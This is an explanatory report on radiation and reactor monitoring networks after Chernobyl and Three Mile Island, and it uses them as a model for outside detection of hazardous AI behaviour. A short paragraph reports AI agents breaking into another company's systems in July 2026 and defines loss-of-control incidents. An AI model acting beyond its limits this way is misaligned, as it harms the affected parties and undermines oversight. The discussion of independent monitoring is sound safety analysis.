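# Government monitoring of technology hazards as a model for detecting hazardous AI behaviour

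## What a monitoring network does and who controls it

A monitoring network is a set of instruments or observers that measure a hazard regularly and send the results to a common place. Governments use such networks to watch for radiation, toxic air, leaking gas and nuclear explosions, and have often ordered them after an accident, as European states did after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986. A network has to catch a rare dangerous event without raising false alarms on thousands of ordinary days. It also has to work when some of the people involved have a stake in the results. The operator, meaning the company or body that runs the hazardous plant or system, usually has the most to lose from a bad reading. The sensor operator is the body that runs the instruments, and in some networks it is also the operator.

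### One measurement, from sensor to website

Germany's radiation network is a convenient example because its staff have described nearly every step. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) runs about 1,700 probes in a grid of roughly 20 by 20 kilometres, with more near nuclear plants, according to BfS's *Monitoring of the ambient gamma dose rate*. Each probe measures the gamma radiation dose in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h). The natural level in Germany ranges from 0.05 to 0.18 µSv/h, depending on the place.

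A radiation probe's location can cause errors in its readings. *The German Dose Rate Monitoring Network and Implemented Data Harmonization Techniques* (Stöhlker, Bleher and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule that a probe should stand one metre above flat natural grassland, with no building within 20 metres. The main expense in following this rule is the cable trench, and some other European operators save money by fixing probes to walls or roofs. During rain at two test sites, a probe on a wall registered only half the rise in radiation that a probe in the open did. Fallout from an accident also settles on the ground, so a wall probe would probably understate that too.

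The sensor may also be the wrong kind for the hazard. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)* (Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2020) reports that a cloud of radioactive ruthenium crossed Europe in autumn 2017 at concentrations too low for dose-rate probes to detect. Stations that draw air through filters did detect it. But at most of those stations, someone changes the filter by hand once or twice a week and a laboratory then measures it, so a result can take more than a week.

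BfS then calibrates each probe by exposing it to caesium sources at three known dose rates and calculating its own conversion factor. It also puts the probe in a lead-walled chamber to measure how many counts the detector tube produces by itself. About every three years, though not always on schedule, technicians take a weak source to the site and test the whole installation, from the probe to the central server. Fewer than 1 in 100 probes failed this test in the five years before Stöhlker and colleagues wrote. Without such tests, a drifting probe is hard to spot because it keeps sending plausible readings.

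In 1984 staff had to telephone each station in turn, and a warning office needed seven to eight hours to collect a full set of readings, according to BfS's *What's the purpose of an ODL measuring system?* (ODL is the German abbreviation for local dose rate). Now it takes about ten minutes. About 1,500 of the stations report over mobile phone networks, which a large power cut or a provider's failure could interrupt, so BfS has been testing satellite links as a backup.

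The first alarm comes from a small computer at the station. Every minute it takes the recent readings, discards the peaks, and calculates a threshold from what remains:

alarm threshold = mean + 6 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings scatter. For a typical background of 0.08 µSv/h, Stöhlker and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.11 µSv/h. If readings stay above it for more than three minutes, the station sends its data at once and then every ten minutes. The threshold adjusts when snow covers the ground and blocks radiation from below. The drawback, in principle, is that a slow enough rise in radiation would raise the threshold too.

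When two stations less than 30 kilometres apart report raised levels within the same hour, the system alerts the officer on duty by mobile phone, and the officer has an hour to analyse the situation. BfS keeps a team on call day and night for this, as BfS's *The ODL measuring network* describes. The officer checks the weather radar for rain and the equipment for faults. BfS's *Information on the interpretation of ODL measuring results* lists many such faults. An ageing tube can count pulses twice and so double the reading. Strong wind can make the wire inside the tube vibrate, which produces pulses that look like radiation. An officer who has seen a hundred rain alarms may misjudge the next one as rain too.

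Whether anyone responds to a reading depends on an action level, a measured value at which someone has a duty to investigate or act. The German alarm threshold creates only a duty to investigate. Federal and state authorities decide on measures to protect the population, and would consider the readings alongside forecasts of where the radioactive cloud was heading. A network can detect a release and still achieve little if nobody has a duty to respond, or if the people responsible wait for one another.

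The last step is public release, which means publishing measurements to anyone, with or without delay, aggregation or redaction. BfS puts hourly averages online before anyone has checked them and removes those that later fail the check. It warns visitors that these are unverified raw data. A worn-out detector tube can show up on the public map as a doubling of radiation. Checking first would prevent such false alarms, but it would also give the sensor operator time to decide what the public gets to see.

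### Who controls the network

Two networks with identical sensors can differ completely in whom they serve. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. Who owns the sensors and pays for them?
2. Who operates them?
3. Who receives the data by right, without having to ask?
4. What does the public see, and when?

Under the Radiation Protection Act, Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) owns and operates most of the country's radiation sensors. Most of the federal sensors stand on public land. The federal states run additional sensors within 25 kilometres of nuclear plants and exchange data with BfS. The public can see hourly values on a website and download the data for free through a standard interface that BfS provides.

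A publicly owned network may still restrict the use of its data. The Basque Country in northern Spain also has a public radiation network, but the network owns its data, and outsiders need its authorisation to use the measurements behind *Calculation of the Increase in Dose Rate Due to Precipitation* (Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2026). European countries pool their readings on a platform called EURDEP, which has two levels of access. A restricted map gives full access to the monitoring data, while a public map shows averages and maxima over the past 24 hours, grouped into hexagons. In both cases, the country or body that supplied the data keeps the copyright.

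A monitoring network can be called "independent" in several senses. Its instruments are independent if the operator cannot move, adjust or switch off the sensors. Its funding is independent if the operator cannot withhold it. Its interpretation is independent if someone other than the operator decides what a reading means, including whether an alarm was false. If a plant paid for sensors that a public agency ran, the plant would not control the sensors but could still cut their funding. An agency could also own every sensor and still rely on the plant's engineers to explain each spike.

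Interpretation is the easiest of these to overlook. Under EURDEP's rules, nobody may act on the data without first consulting the provider. There are good reasons for this, since the provider knows its own stations and their faults, and a separate European system notifies governments of an emergency. But a country that saw a worrying rise in a neighbour's readings would have to ask that neighbour about it before acting. If the release had come from there, the neighbour would have a stake in how the rise was explained.

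Independence from industry does not guarantee that the sensors work either. RadNet, the radiation network of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), belongs to a regulator. McMahon's *Inspector General Faults EPA Radiation Monitoring* quotes a federal audit which found that 25 of RadNet's 124 monitors were out of service on 11 March 2011, the day the Fukushima accident began in Japan, and had been for an average of 130 days. The auditors, EPA OIG (2012), also sampled 12 monitors and found that six had gone more than eight weeks without a new filter, two of them more than 300 days. Filters were supposed to be changed twice a week. The audit attributed the failures to low priority, missing parts and weak oversight of the contractor. The auditors later found that the network had improved, according to McMahon's *EPA Radiation Monitoring Back Up to Snuff Inspector General*, which also notes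 that the agency relied on volunteers to change the filters on schedule.

The strictest standard is independent detection: finding a hazard without relying on instruments, records or disclosures that the party causing it controls.

### Missed events and false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm that sounds when the hazard is absent. Any sensor operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss more real events.

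Take an imaginary network of 1,000 sensors, each of which takes a reading every ten minutes. That makes 144 readings per sensor per day, or 144,000 in all. Suppose the chance that a harmless reading sets off the alarm is 1 in 100,000, which sounds very safe. The network will still produce

144,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1.4 false alarms a day,

or more than 500 a year. A duty officer who gets one or two of these every day will soon stop rushing to the screen.

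The network could instead assign each sensor one neighbour and sound the alarm only if both exceed the threshold in the same ten minutes. If the errors are independent, so that a false reading at one sensor makes one at the other no more likely, the two probabilities multiply to 1 in 10 billion. At 144,000 readings a day, that is one false alarm in about 190 years.

The German rule is looser. On a 20-kilometre grid, each sensor has eight neighbours within 30 kilometres, and the two alarms may come up to an hour apart. Under those conditions, the interval between false alerts in the imaginary network falls from 190 years to a little under four, so they would still rarely wake an officer.

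Requiring two neighbouring sensors to agree before raising an alarm means missing more real events. If each sensor independently had a 90% chance of detecting a real release, the chance that both would detect it would be 81%, so the share of missed releases would rise from 10% to 19%. A narrow plume that passed over only one sensor would never raise the alarm.

The larger problem is the assumption of independence, because a band of rain can raise readings at several stations at once. Soil gives off radon, a radioactive gas, whose decay products stick to dust in the air. Rain carries them to the ground, where they emit gamma radiation as they decay, with half-lives of 20 to 30 minutes. This can raise a reading by up to 0.15 µSv/h (Stöhlker et al.), several times the gap between a normal reading and the alarm threshold.

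*Characterization of precipitation-induced radon progeny deposition events using a city-scale sensor network* (Das, Abgrall and colleagues, 2025) describes heavy rain in Chicago on 1 December 2023. When the rain set in, radon-related radiation rose at all the nearby sensors, well beyond what the amount of rain would have predicted, and the peak moved east across the city. The researchers suspect the cause was that the air had passed over uranium-rich parts of Wyoming a few days earlier. Even a network that corrected for rainfall would therefore have been wrong at all those sensors at once. Das and colleagues also note that several sensors together could distinguish unusual rain from a malfunction, which a single sensor could not. Agreement between neighbouring sensors is thus strong evidence against a broken instrument, but hardly any evidence against a natural cause that affects them all.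 Sangiorgi and colleagues accordingly warn that high values at several nearby stations need not mean a real increase in radiation levels.

Suppose that one in ten of the 1.44 daily false alarms comes from rain, and that rain which trips one sensor also trips its assigned neighbour half the time. Both figures are invented but plausible. Then 1.44 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.07, false alarms a day would pass the two-sensor test, and the officer's phone would ring about once a fortnight instead of once in 190 years.

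One remedy is to set a higher alarm threshold for wet weather. *Gamma Dose Rate Measurements in Northern Spain* (Alegría, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Bilbao station in the Basque network does this. In 2009 its threshold was 0.0841 µSv/h in dry weather and 0.0941 in wet. On 1 August that year, a rainstorm still caused a false alarm by raising the reading from 0.08 to 0.095. The wet-weather threshold could be raised further, but *Detection of rain events in radiological early warning networks with spectro-dosimetric systems* (Dąbrowski, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2017) points out that a real release may raise readings only as much as rain does, or even less. A threshold high enough to prevent false alarms in every rainstorm would therefore miss such a release.

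Additional data can help staff work out what caused a rise in radiation. Alegría and colleagues (2026) model how much radiation a given rainfall should add, so that staff can look for any increase the rain does not explain. In the events they present in detail, the correlation between predicted and measured increases ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, and they call the model a proof of concept. At about 20 sites near nuclear plants, BfS has added probes that identify which radioactive substances are present. These probes can distinguish radon products from reactor products at the same dose rate, which adjusting a threshold cannot do.

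### The question about AI

The question of whether this kind of monitoring could work for AI has become pressing since July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its role is roughly that of a plant's operator. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web, running code or sending messages. These actions may leave a trace, meaning a record on a system outside the developer's control, such as a login on another company's server. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts against its instructions or limits without a human directing it to, although the bodies that count such events define them differently. The question is whether anyone other than the developer can detect hazardous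 behaviour by AI systems regularly and early enough to act on it, and if so, who should own the sensors, who should receive the data, and how much the public should see.

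## European radiation sensors after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told the outside world nothing for more than two days. The accident came to light after a portal monitor set off an alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on Sweden's Baltic coast. A portal monitor is a frame that workers walk through when they leave the controlled area, and this one was installed to stop them carrying contamination out, not to detect accidents abroad.

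NV's *Радиация на ботинке* ("Radiation on a shoe") follows Cliff Robinson, a chemist at the plant, through the morning of Monday 28 April. At seven he set off the monitor's alarm on his way back from brushing his teeth, although he had not yet entered the reactor hall. He set it off again on a second attempt but not on a third, and he and the technician on duty decided the monitor needed calibrating. By nine, workers were queuing at the monitor because everyone who tried to pass set it off. Robinson took a shoe from one of them, carried it to the laboratory in a plastic bag and tested it on a germanium detector, which can tell radioactive substances apart.

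At first, the plant's managers thought the leak was their own. *Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, describes how staff also found contamination on the ground outside and managers evacuated part of the site. In an account reproduced by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, Forsmark's radiology supervisor, Lars Wahlström, recalled telephoning Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear research centre. He learned that its managers were in a crisis meeting because they suspected one of their own laboratories. Comparing readings from different places cleared both sites, because levels were up along the whole Swedish east coast and in Finland, which a leak at one plant could hardly explain.

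Sweden was well prepared for a nuclear accident at home. In *Chernobyl*, Bengtsson, the head of the national radiation protection institute, explained that the emergency organisation mainly served the country's own 12 reactors and that responsibility lay with the counties that had nuclear sites. A detector measures the radiation at its location but cannot show where it came from. If someone had been able to see readings from around the Baltic on one map that morning, staff at Forsmark and Studsvik would probably have stopped suspecting their own sites sooner.

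### What governments told the public

Finnish and Swedish authorities had detected raised radiation levels before they knew the cause. Demokraatti's *40 vuotta Tshernobylistä* (2026) reports that Finnish television viewers learned it during a news broadcast on the evening of 28 April, just after TASS, the Soviet news agency, had reported an accident at a nuclear plant. Within the Soviet Union, the May Day celebrations went ahead, according to Jauns.lv's *Padomju režīma nolaidība, kas salauza dzīves*. People there could learn more from Radio Liberty, an American-funded station. Its first report, which RFE/RL has republished, put the increase in Norway at six times the normal level and said that about 600 workers had left Forsmark.

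In France, the state radiation protection service, the SCPRI, both measured the fallout and judged for the public whether it was dangerous. It announced that the fallout posed no danger to health, while some neighbouring countries were restricting the sale of fresh vegetables. Critics accused it of publishing too few measurements, too late for anyone to check its claim. In 1986 a group of citizens in the south-east founded CRIIRAD, the Commission for Independent Research and Information on Radioactivity, which set up its own laboratory and took its own samples. A criminal investigation into the official handling of the fallout ended many years later without a trial.

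The SCPRI had no connection with the Soviet plant, but critics objected, mainly because it controlled both the interpretation and the publication of the readings. A second laboratory was a sensible answer, since anyone could now compare two sets of measurements. But the small association that ran it could not cover France with permanent stations or force the state to withdraw a food from sale.

### The duty to inform other countries

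Western European governments already had a legal duty to monitor radioactivity when Chernobyl exploded. The Euratom Treaty, which created a common European body for nuclear energy, took effect on 1 January 1958, as Ryan (2017) notes in *Monitoring Strategy for the Atmospheric Compartment in Europe*. Article 35, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), obliges each member state to monitor radioactivity continuously in air, water and soil. It also gives the European Commission a right of access to the monitoring facilities to verify that they work. Article 36 obliges the national authorities to report the results to the Commission "periodically".

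Between 1990 and 1993, the Commission agreed with each member state separately on the procedure for visits under its right of access, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2007)847* (2007). The treaty had taken effect more than thirty years earlier.

Periodic reporting is also slow by design. The results go into a data bank that the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, set up at Ispra in Italy in 1988. *30 years of European Commission Radioactivity Environmental Monitoring data bank (REMdb)* (Sangiorgi, Hernández Ceballos and colleagues, 2019) describes how a national laboratory measures a sample, a national contact point submits the result, and staff at Ispra check it and show it back to the country for approval. When the paper appeared, the public could freely download records up to 2011, but had to request later ones until the Commission published the corresponding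 monitoring report. Laboratories also often left out results they considered too low to report. The bank holds more than five million records and is valuable for research, but nobody could use it to follow a radioactive cloud.

Chernobyl led the Council of the European Communities to require faster reporting of radiological emergencies. Its *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements*, usually called Decision 87/600/Euratom, requires a member state in a radiological emergency to notify the Commission and the countries likely to be affected "forthwith". The state must then supply what it knows about the place and time of the event, the presumed cause, the substances released, the weather, and the measurements in the environment and in food. The Commission forwards this information at once to the other member states, which must report the protective measures they have taken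 and, at intervals, readings from their own monitoring facilities.

The duty to notify, however, begins only when a government decides on large-scale steps to protect its population. No rise in radiation is enough by itself. This spares everyone a stream of notices about harmless fluctuations, but it leaves the first judgement to each government, including one whose own plant has leaked. A government that took the French view of 1986, that the fallout called for no general precautions, would not have to notify its neighbours under this Decision. Even when the duty applies, a government must supply details only "as far as practicable and appropriate" and without jeopardising national security.

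The text also does not require governments to publish their measurements, although Sangiorgi and colleagues write in their 2020 paper on the data platform that it does. The nearest provision only requires a state to tell the Commission how it is informing the public. Recipients may use the information they receive without restriction unless the notifying state supplied it in confidence.

ECURIE is the notification system that carries out the Decision. *International data and information exchange in Europe* (De Cort, de Vries and colleagues, 2011) describes contact points that must be reachable day and night, unannounced tests several times a year and one full exercise annually. But staff had to type in the messages by hand, which severely limited how many measurements a country could send, so the Commission moved the measurements to a separate, automatic system, the European Radiological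 Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP).

### From a German probe to a European map

Several countries had automatic sensors before 1986, and many more installed them afterwards. Britain began in 1988 with 92 monitors that reported every hour. Germany had over 2,000 sensors by 1993, according to *Early warning for the next Chernobyl* (Horten, 1993). Their readings went to a central database at the environment ministry in Bonn, which was open to 58 state offices and four federal agencies.

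Germany's present network covers the whole country in a regular grid. Sangiorgi and colleagues report that other countries placed their sensors along their borders, around nuclear plants or near large towns. A border chain makes sense for a country without reactors, since any radioactive cloud must come from outside. A ring around a plant gives the earliest warning of a leak there, but is less useful for showing where fallout from elsewhere has come down. The German grid is well suited to mapping such fallout, but it requires maintaining probes in many places where nothing is likely to happen.

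Germany also tried to place sensors closer to the reactors that worried it most. Horten describes a plan for a "gamma curtain" of monitors around plants in the former Soviet Union. It would have cost no more than 26 million Ecu (the currency unit that preceded the euro), while bringing eastern Europe's plants up to western safety standards might have cost 17 billion. A Russian expert, Illya Lukhtariov, recommended 50 to 60 sensors at different heights and distances around each plant, because a plume near the ground can be only a few metres wide and pass between them. The planners found this "grandiose" and settled for fewer. The German ministry was also paying for pilot systems at three Russian plants, which were to send their data by satellite to Moscow and from there to Germany.

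EURDEP was a more modest project that connected the networks countries already had. Sangiorgi and colleagues write that the first exchange took place in 1985, when six countries with about 300 stations sent each other data by e-mail once a week. The date is probably a misprint for 1995, since 1985 was before the accident and the same paper gives 1994 as the year of the launch. Decort and Devries (1997), in *The European-Union Radiological Data Exchange Platform (EURDEP)*, also trace the project to a workshop in June 1994. At the time they wrote, twelve countries were exchanging data weekly.

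Participation was voluntary at first but is now compulsory for EU member states. Other countries usually join under a memorandum of understanding. De Cort and colleagues counted 35 countries and about 4,400 dose-rate stations in 2011. The 2020 paper gives 39 countries and more than 5,500 stations. Growth seems to have levelled off since then, because the Joint Research Centre still reports about 5,500 stations on its public map. Its list of *EURDEP Data provider organisations* has 44 bodies from 40 countries and territories, including Russia.

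A probe in Bavaria sends its readings to BfS, which passes them on in the common format. Three central nodes, at Ispra, at the Commission in Luxembourg and at BfS itself in Freiburg, each collect the data from all the national servers. If one node fails, the others still have all the data. Ispra checks the data, loads them into a database and puts them on the maps.

Each reading is labelled non-verified, verified or non-plausible. BfS can send a value before anyone has checked it and update the label later. Some countries correct or delete bad readings but never change the label on good ones. A "non-verified" value from one of these countries may therefore have passed every check, but a user who does not know that country's practice cannot tell.

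The rules require countries to send data at least once a day in normal times and at least every two hours in an emergency. Many send it hourly all year round. This is sensible, because a system that reports more often only in an emergency depends on someone noticing the emergency first.

An organisation that contributes its data to EURDEP gets full access to everyone else's, as De Cort explained in a 2018 presentation. That gives even a cautious government a reason to take part. According to his slides, a country whose dose-rate data have been missing for 48 hours receives an automatic reminder every six hours and cannot opt out. The automatic notice about an unusually high value is optional because EURDEP has no alerting function of its own. As a result, the platform follows up missing data more strictly than high readings.

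The public gets less. In 2018 each country could delay the release of its data on the public site, and visitors could not download anything. The basic map now gives averages and maxima for the past 24 hours. Suppose a station normally measures 0.08 µSv/h and the level doubles for a single hour. The daily average then rises only to

(23 × 0.08 + 0.16) / 24 ≈ 0.083 µSv/h,

an increase of 4% that nobody would notice. The maximum still gives it away, though without the hour at which it occurred. Anyone who wants the timing can turn to the Joint Research Centre's advanced map, which now offers hourly averages for up to 35 days back.

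### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

Nearly all of these stations measure the dose rate, which may not rise detectably after a distant accident. De Cort and colleagues report that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the highest concentrations of radioactive material in European air were 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than after Chernobyl, and the dose-rate probes registered nothing. Only samplers that draw large volumes of air through a filter detected the traces. The Commission asked countries for air data. About 12 supplied it in the standard format and another 17 in other formats, and staff had to convert some of the files by hand.

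At the end of September 2017, air filters at monitoring stations in several European countries began to collect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. Stations had previously detected it across the continent only after Chernobyl. Sangiorgi and colleagues report daily averages of 10 to over 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre in parts of central and eastern Europe. At 100 millibecquerels, one atom decays every ten seconds on average in each cubic metre of air.

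The passing cloud was harmless. For Budapest, the paper cites an estimate that it gave a person outdoors an external dose of 9 × 10⁻⁸ millisieverts. A typical German station measures that much natural radiation in about four seconds, so lower alarm thresholds would not have helped the dose-rate probes detect the cloud. An air sampler can detect such a cloud because it collects radioactive material on a filter over time. If it draws in, say, 500 cubic metres an hour for a day at 100 millibecquerels per cubic metre, its filter ends up with 1,200 becquerels, which a laboratory can measure easily.

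The filters could not show directly where the ruthenium came from. To find out, researchers combine the measurements with weather models. They pick a possible place and time of release, calculate how the wind would have spread and thinned the cloud, and compare the result with what each station found:

concentration at a station = amount released × dilution factor for that station

The model supplies the dilution factors. If the assumed place and time are right, a single value for the amount released should fit the readings from all the stations reasonably well, including those that found nothing; otherwise, no value will. Because the method estimates location and quantity together, an error in one can hide an error in the other. A larger release from further away, for example, may produce similar readings. Filters that stay in place for a week make the estimate harder because they record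 only the average over that week. A cloud that passes in one day at 70 millibecquerels per cubic metre gives the same weekly average as one that stays all week at 10.

The French radiation protection institute, IRSN, concluded in November 2017 that the release had probably occurred between the Volga and the Urals, and estimated its size at 100 to 300 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels). Sangiorgi and colleagues also cite work by Shershakov and others, published in a Russian meteorological journal, which supports a source on the ground in the southern or central Urals. A reactor accident would have released other substances, such as iodine and caesium, so finding ruthenium alone suggested a plant that reprocesses spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a reprocessing complex in the southern Urals.

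Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants had had an accident, and kept denying it after Russia's own weather service reported raised ruthenium levels at stations in the southern Urals. The European measurements made it very hard to deny that a large release had occurred, and they narrowed down the region fairly well. They could not identify the building, explain what went wrong inside it, or reliably show how much radiation people close to the source had received. To find out, investigators would have needed samples from near the plant or the plant's records, and Russia controlled access to both.

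European law offered little leverage over Russia, which is outside the EU and so not bound by Decision 87/600. The decision did not require member states to send an emergency notification either, because none had reason to take widespread protective measures. Russia does belong to the worldwide Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted in 1986, but that applies to releases that could matter for radiation safety in another country. Given the levels found in Europe, Russia could have argued that it owed no notification even if one of its plants was the source. Russia also contributes data to EURDEP, but doing so does not commit a country to explaining other countries' readings.

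The Commission would have had more power over a member state. In an urgent case, it could have ordered the state under article 38 to prevent a breach of the radiation safety standards, and gone straight to the European Court of Justice if the state did not comply. It could also have inspected the state's monitoring facilities under article 35, but that article gives no right to enter the plant that caused the release.

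## Reactor data after Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost its cooling and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could not get reliable figures from the plant during the accident.

Radiation readings caused confusion from the first day. Time reported that a state engineer put the radiation downwind of the plant at 1 millirem per hour (10 µSv/h), while the president of Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, gave 2 to 3 millirem at the edge of the site. Both figures could have been right, since they came from different places and probably different times. William Scranton, the lieutenant governor, told reporters that the company had given conflicting information.

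On 30 March, a helicopter crew measured a much higher dose rate, 1,200 millirem per hour, in the air above the plant's stack. Staff at NRC headquarters had heard that the plant's waste gas tanks were full, and had just calculated that venting them would produce a dose rate on the ground outside that was, by coincidence, also 1,200. They took the reading as confirmation. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, they did not know whether the reading was taken on or off the site, or from the ground or a helicopter. Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had a colleague tell the state that the governor should order an evacuation. The colleague apparently chose the distance, 10 miles downwind, on his own. The report about the tanks was wrong. The governor did not order a general evacuation, but later that day he advised pregnant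 women and small children within five miles to leave.

Anyone exposed to 1,200 millirem per hour would receive a year's worth of the area's natural radiation in five or six minutes. But the helicopter took this reading above the stack, where there were no residents and the gas had hardly mixed with the surrounding air. Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident* quotes the NRC's later estimate for the whole accident, which was less than 100 millirem at the site boundary and an average of about 1 millirem for the two million people in the area. The helicopter reading was probably accurate, but without knowing the height, location and source, officials could not tell whether it indicated an emergency.

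### The Emergency Response Data System

During the accident, plant staff read figures to the NRC over the telephone. The NRC's August 2022 guidance, *Emergency Response Data System*, reports that the calls took too long, updates were hard to get, and errors were so common that experts spent hours on problems that did not exist. Before designing a better system, the NRC settled on a fairly modest role for itself, mainly checking that the plant gave the right advice about protecting people outside. For that it needed four kinds of data: the state of the core and its coolant, conditions in the containment building, the rate at which radioactivity was escaping, and the weather.

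The system took more than a decade to arrive. In 1989 the NRC proposed a link that would use the data systems plants already had, which spared them expensive modifications. Joining was voluntary at first. A rule published in August 1991 made it compulsory, and today it applies to every operating nuclear power plant. As the 2022 guidance sets it out, the system works like this:

1. The plant's own instruments feed the plant's own computer. For pressurised-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, the NRC's list has 30 entries, among them coolant pressure, the temperature where water leaves the core, hydrogen in the containment building and wind direction.
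2. Software at the plant picks out these values and labels the quality of each, for example as good or suspect.
3. When the plant declares an Alert, the second-lowest of four emergency classes, or anything higher, its staff must open the link as soon as possible and within one hour at most. The NRC's computers can accept or refuse a connection but cannot start one.
4. The plant then sends a fresh set of values every 15 seconds over a secure internet connection. A checksum, a number calculated from the contents of each set, shows whether anything changed on the way.
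5. The NRC stores the values and displays them at its operations centre in Maryland and at its regional offices.

The NRC also keeps a library that describes each value a plant sends and gives its unit. For a water level, the library also names the zero point, such as the top of the fuel or the bottom of a tank, because "two feet" means different things in the two cases. This context was missing in 1979. Plants must report any change to the library within 30 days.

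The guidance on choosing sensors is also sensible. If a plant has one pressure gauge that runs from −5 to +5 pounds per square inch and another that runs from −5 to +100, it should send readings from the second. The first may be more accurate on a normal day, but it could go off the scale in an accident.

The main weakness is that the plant decides when an emergency has begun, and so when the regulator begins to see data. It does not have to send readings from before it opened the link. If staff took the full hour allowed after declaring an emergency, they could withhold 240 sets of readings without breaking the rule. At Three Mile Island, the accident began at about four in the morning, but the plant did not declare an emergency until shortly before seven. A crew that was equally slow today could leave the link off until nearly eight. The NRC encourages plants to send data all year round,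 which would solve this, but does not require it.

States within ten miles of a plant may also see the data if they sign an agreement with the NRC. Each state can view only the data from within its own emergency zone. Sharing the data is meant to keep state and federal officials from arguing over different numbers, as they might if each collected their own. The guidance does not list the public among the system's users.

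The system largely removes the errors of reporting by telephone, and the NRC tests the connection every quarter. The NRC still depends on the plant for detection, because every automatic reading comes from an instrument that the plant owns and maintains. There is hardly an alternative for conditions inside a reactor, since nobody can measure a core's temperature from outside the plant. Radiation beyond the fence can be measured independently, and the NRC once had its own sensors there.

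### Measuring outside the fence

From 1981 the NRC published quarterly results from a network of thermoluminescent dosimeters around the plants it licensed. These are small crystals that store energy from radiation and give it off as light when a laboratory heats them. The NRC ran the network with participating states to measure radiation during routine operation and to establish a normal level for comparison after an accident.

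A dosimeter needs no electricity or data link, and the plant cannot switch it off. But it records only the total dose since someone last collected it. Natural radiation around Three Mile Island would produce a total of roughly 28 millirem in a quarter. The average dose from the 1979 accident would have added less than 4%, which might well be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, and the dosimeter could not show which day it came. The network was suited to checking afterwards what a plant had released, but was of little use for raising an alarm.

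The NRC closed its dosimeter network after the last quarter of 1997. Plants still had to take and report their own environmental measurements, so some dosimeters remained near the fence, but the regulator lost a nationwide set of readings to compare with the plants' figures.

*What's New*, a page from the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, reports 415 dosimeters within ten miles of the state's nuclear stations in 2009, along with samples of water, sediment, fish, milk and vegetables from 132 places. The agency's *Remote Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plants* describes a live system at seven sites with 11 working reactors. The system combines a data link from the reactors, monitors for the gases that leave the plants, and a network of gamma detectors. The agency collects and monitors the data around the clock, and its software flags unusual events.

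The Illinois reactor link runs at different times from the federal one. Illinois General Assembly's *Title 32*, a section of the state's administrative rules, requires owners to supply the signals that would lead to an emergency declaration in every mode of operation, even when the reactor contains no fuel, and throughout an accident and the recovery. State staff can therefore see signs of trouble before the plant declares an emergency. If a crew failed to recognise an accident for three hours, state staff might notice and could call the plant.

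Illinois's nuclear plants pay for the state's nuclear safety programme. According to a bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, the early fees were a one-time $590,000 for each station and $75,000 a year for each reactor. The annual fee had reached $1.75 million per reactor by 2003. River Cities' Reader's *Investment Will Keep Illinois on the Cutting Edge of Nuclear Safety* reported that a later law raised it to $1.9 million, partly to pay for improvements to the monitoring system. That is about $21 million a year for 11 reactors.

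Because the law sets the fee, an operator who disliked a reading would have to persuade the legislature before it could cut the budget. Other states may find the arrangement hard to copy because Illinois has more reactors than any other state. A state with one reactor would collect $1.9 million from the same fee and would still need people on duty day and night.

### The citizen programme of 1980

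Better data for officials did little for the people around Three Mile Island, many of whom no longer believed what officials told them. The damaged reactor building still contained 44,000 curies of krypton-85, a radioactive gas that the utility planned to vent into the air. NRC staff had concluded that this was safe. At a public hearing in March 1980, one resident answered, "I want to believe you, but I don't." Lancaster County had considered buying its own sensors but dropped the idea after learning that they would cost more than $100,000.

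The US Department of Energy, Pennsylvania's environment department and Pennsylvania State University responded by training residents to take the measurements. *The Citizen Radiation Monitoring Program for the TMI Area* (Baratta, Gricar and Jester, 1981) reports that 12 municipalities near the plant nominated 51 people, among them teachers, secretaries, police officers and a postal carrier. Only about half had taken a course in chemistry or physics. The training took 36 hours over three weeks and included a visit to the university's research reactor. Of the 40 who sat the final exam, 36 passed. The hardest session was on health effects, where the idea of comparing radiation with other risks made people so uneasy that they began to question the rest of the course.

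Krypton-85 gives off mostly beta radiation, which a gamma detector hardly registers. The university tested 12 instruments in a chamber filled with the gas. The gamma detectors showed almost nothing, while readings on thin-windowed Geiger probes rose from fewer than 100 counts a minute to about 2,000 or more. Each municipality received one instrument of each kind. A rise on the Geiger probe alone was probably caused by krypton from the plant, while a rise on both instruments meant something else had happened.

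Every evening the volunteers read the highest, lowest and average values off a paper chart and posted a copy for their neighbours. The next morning a driver took the charts to the state environment department, where staff checked them, corrected errors and sent a summary to the press, the NRC and the utility. Residents could also look at the instruments at any time.

The venting ran from 28 June to 11 July 1980. The volunteers detected krypton on 10 of the 12 days of venting and at 10 of the 12 stations. The largest total skin dose, at a station one mile from the plant, was 0.105 millirem, about a thousandth of the dose a person there receives from natural radiation in a year. The results generally agreed with those of other organisations.

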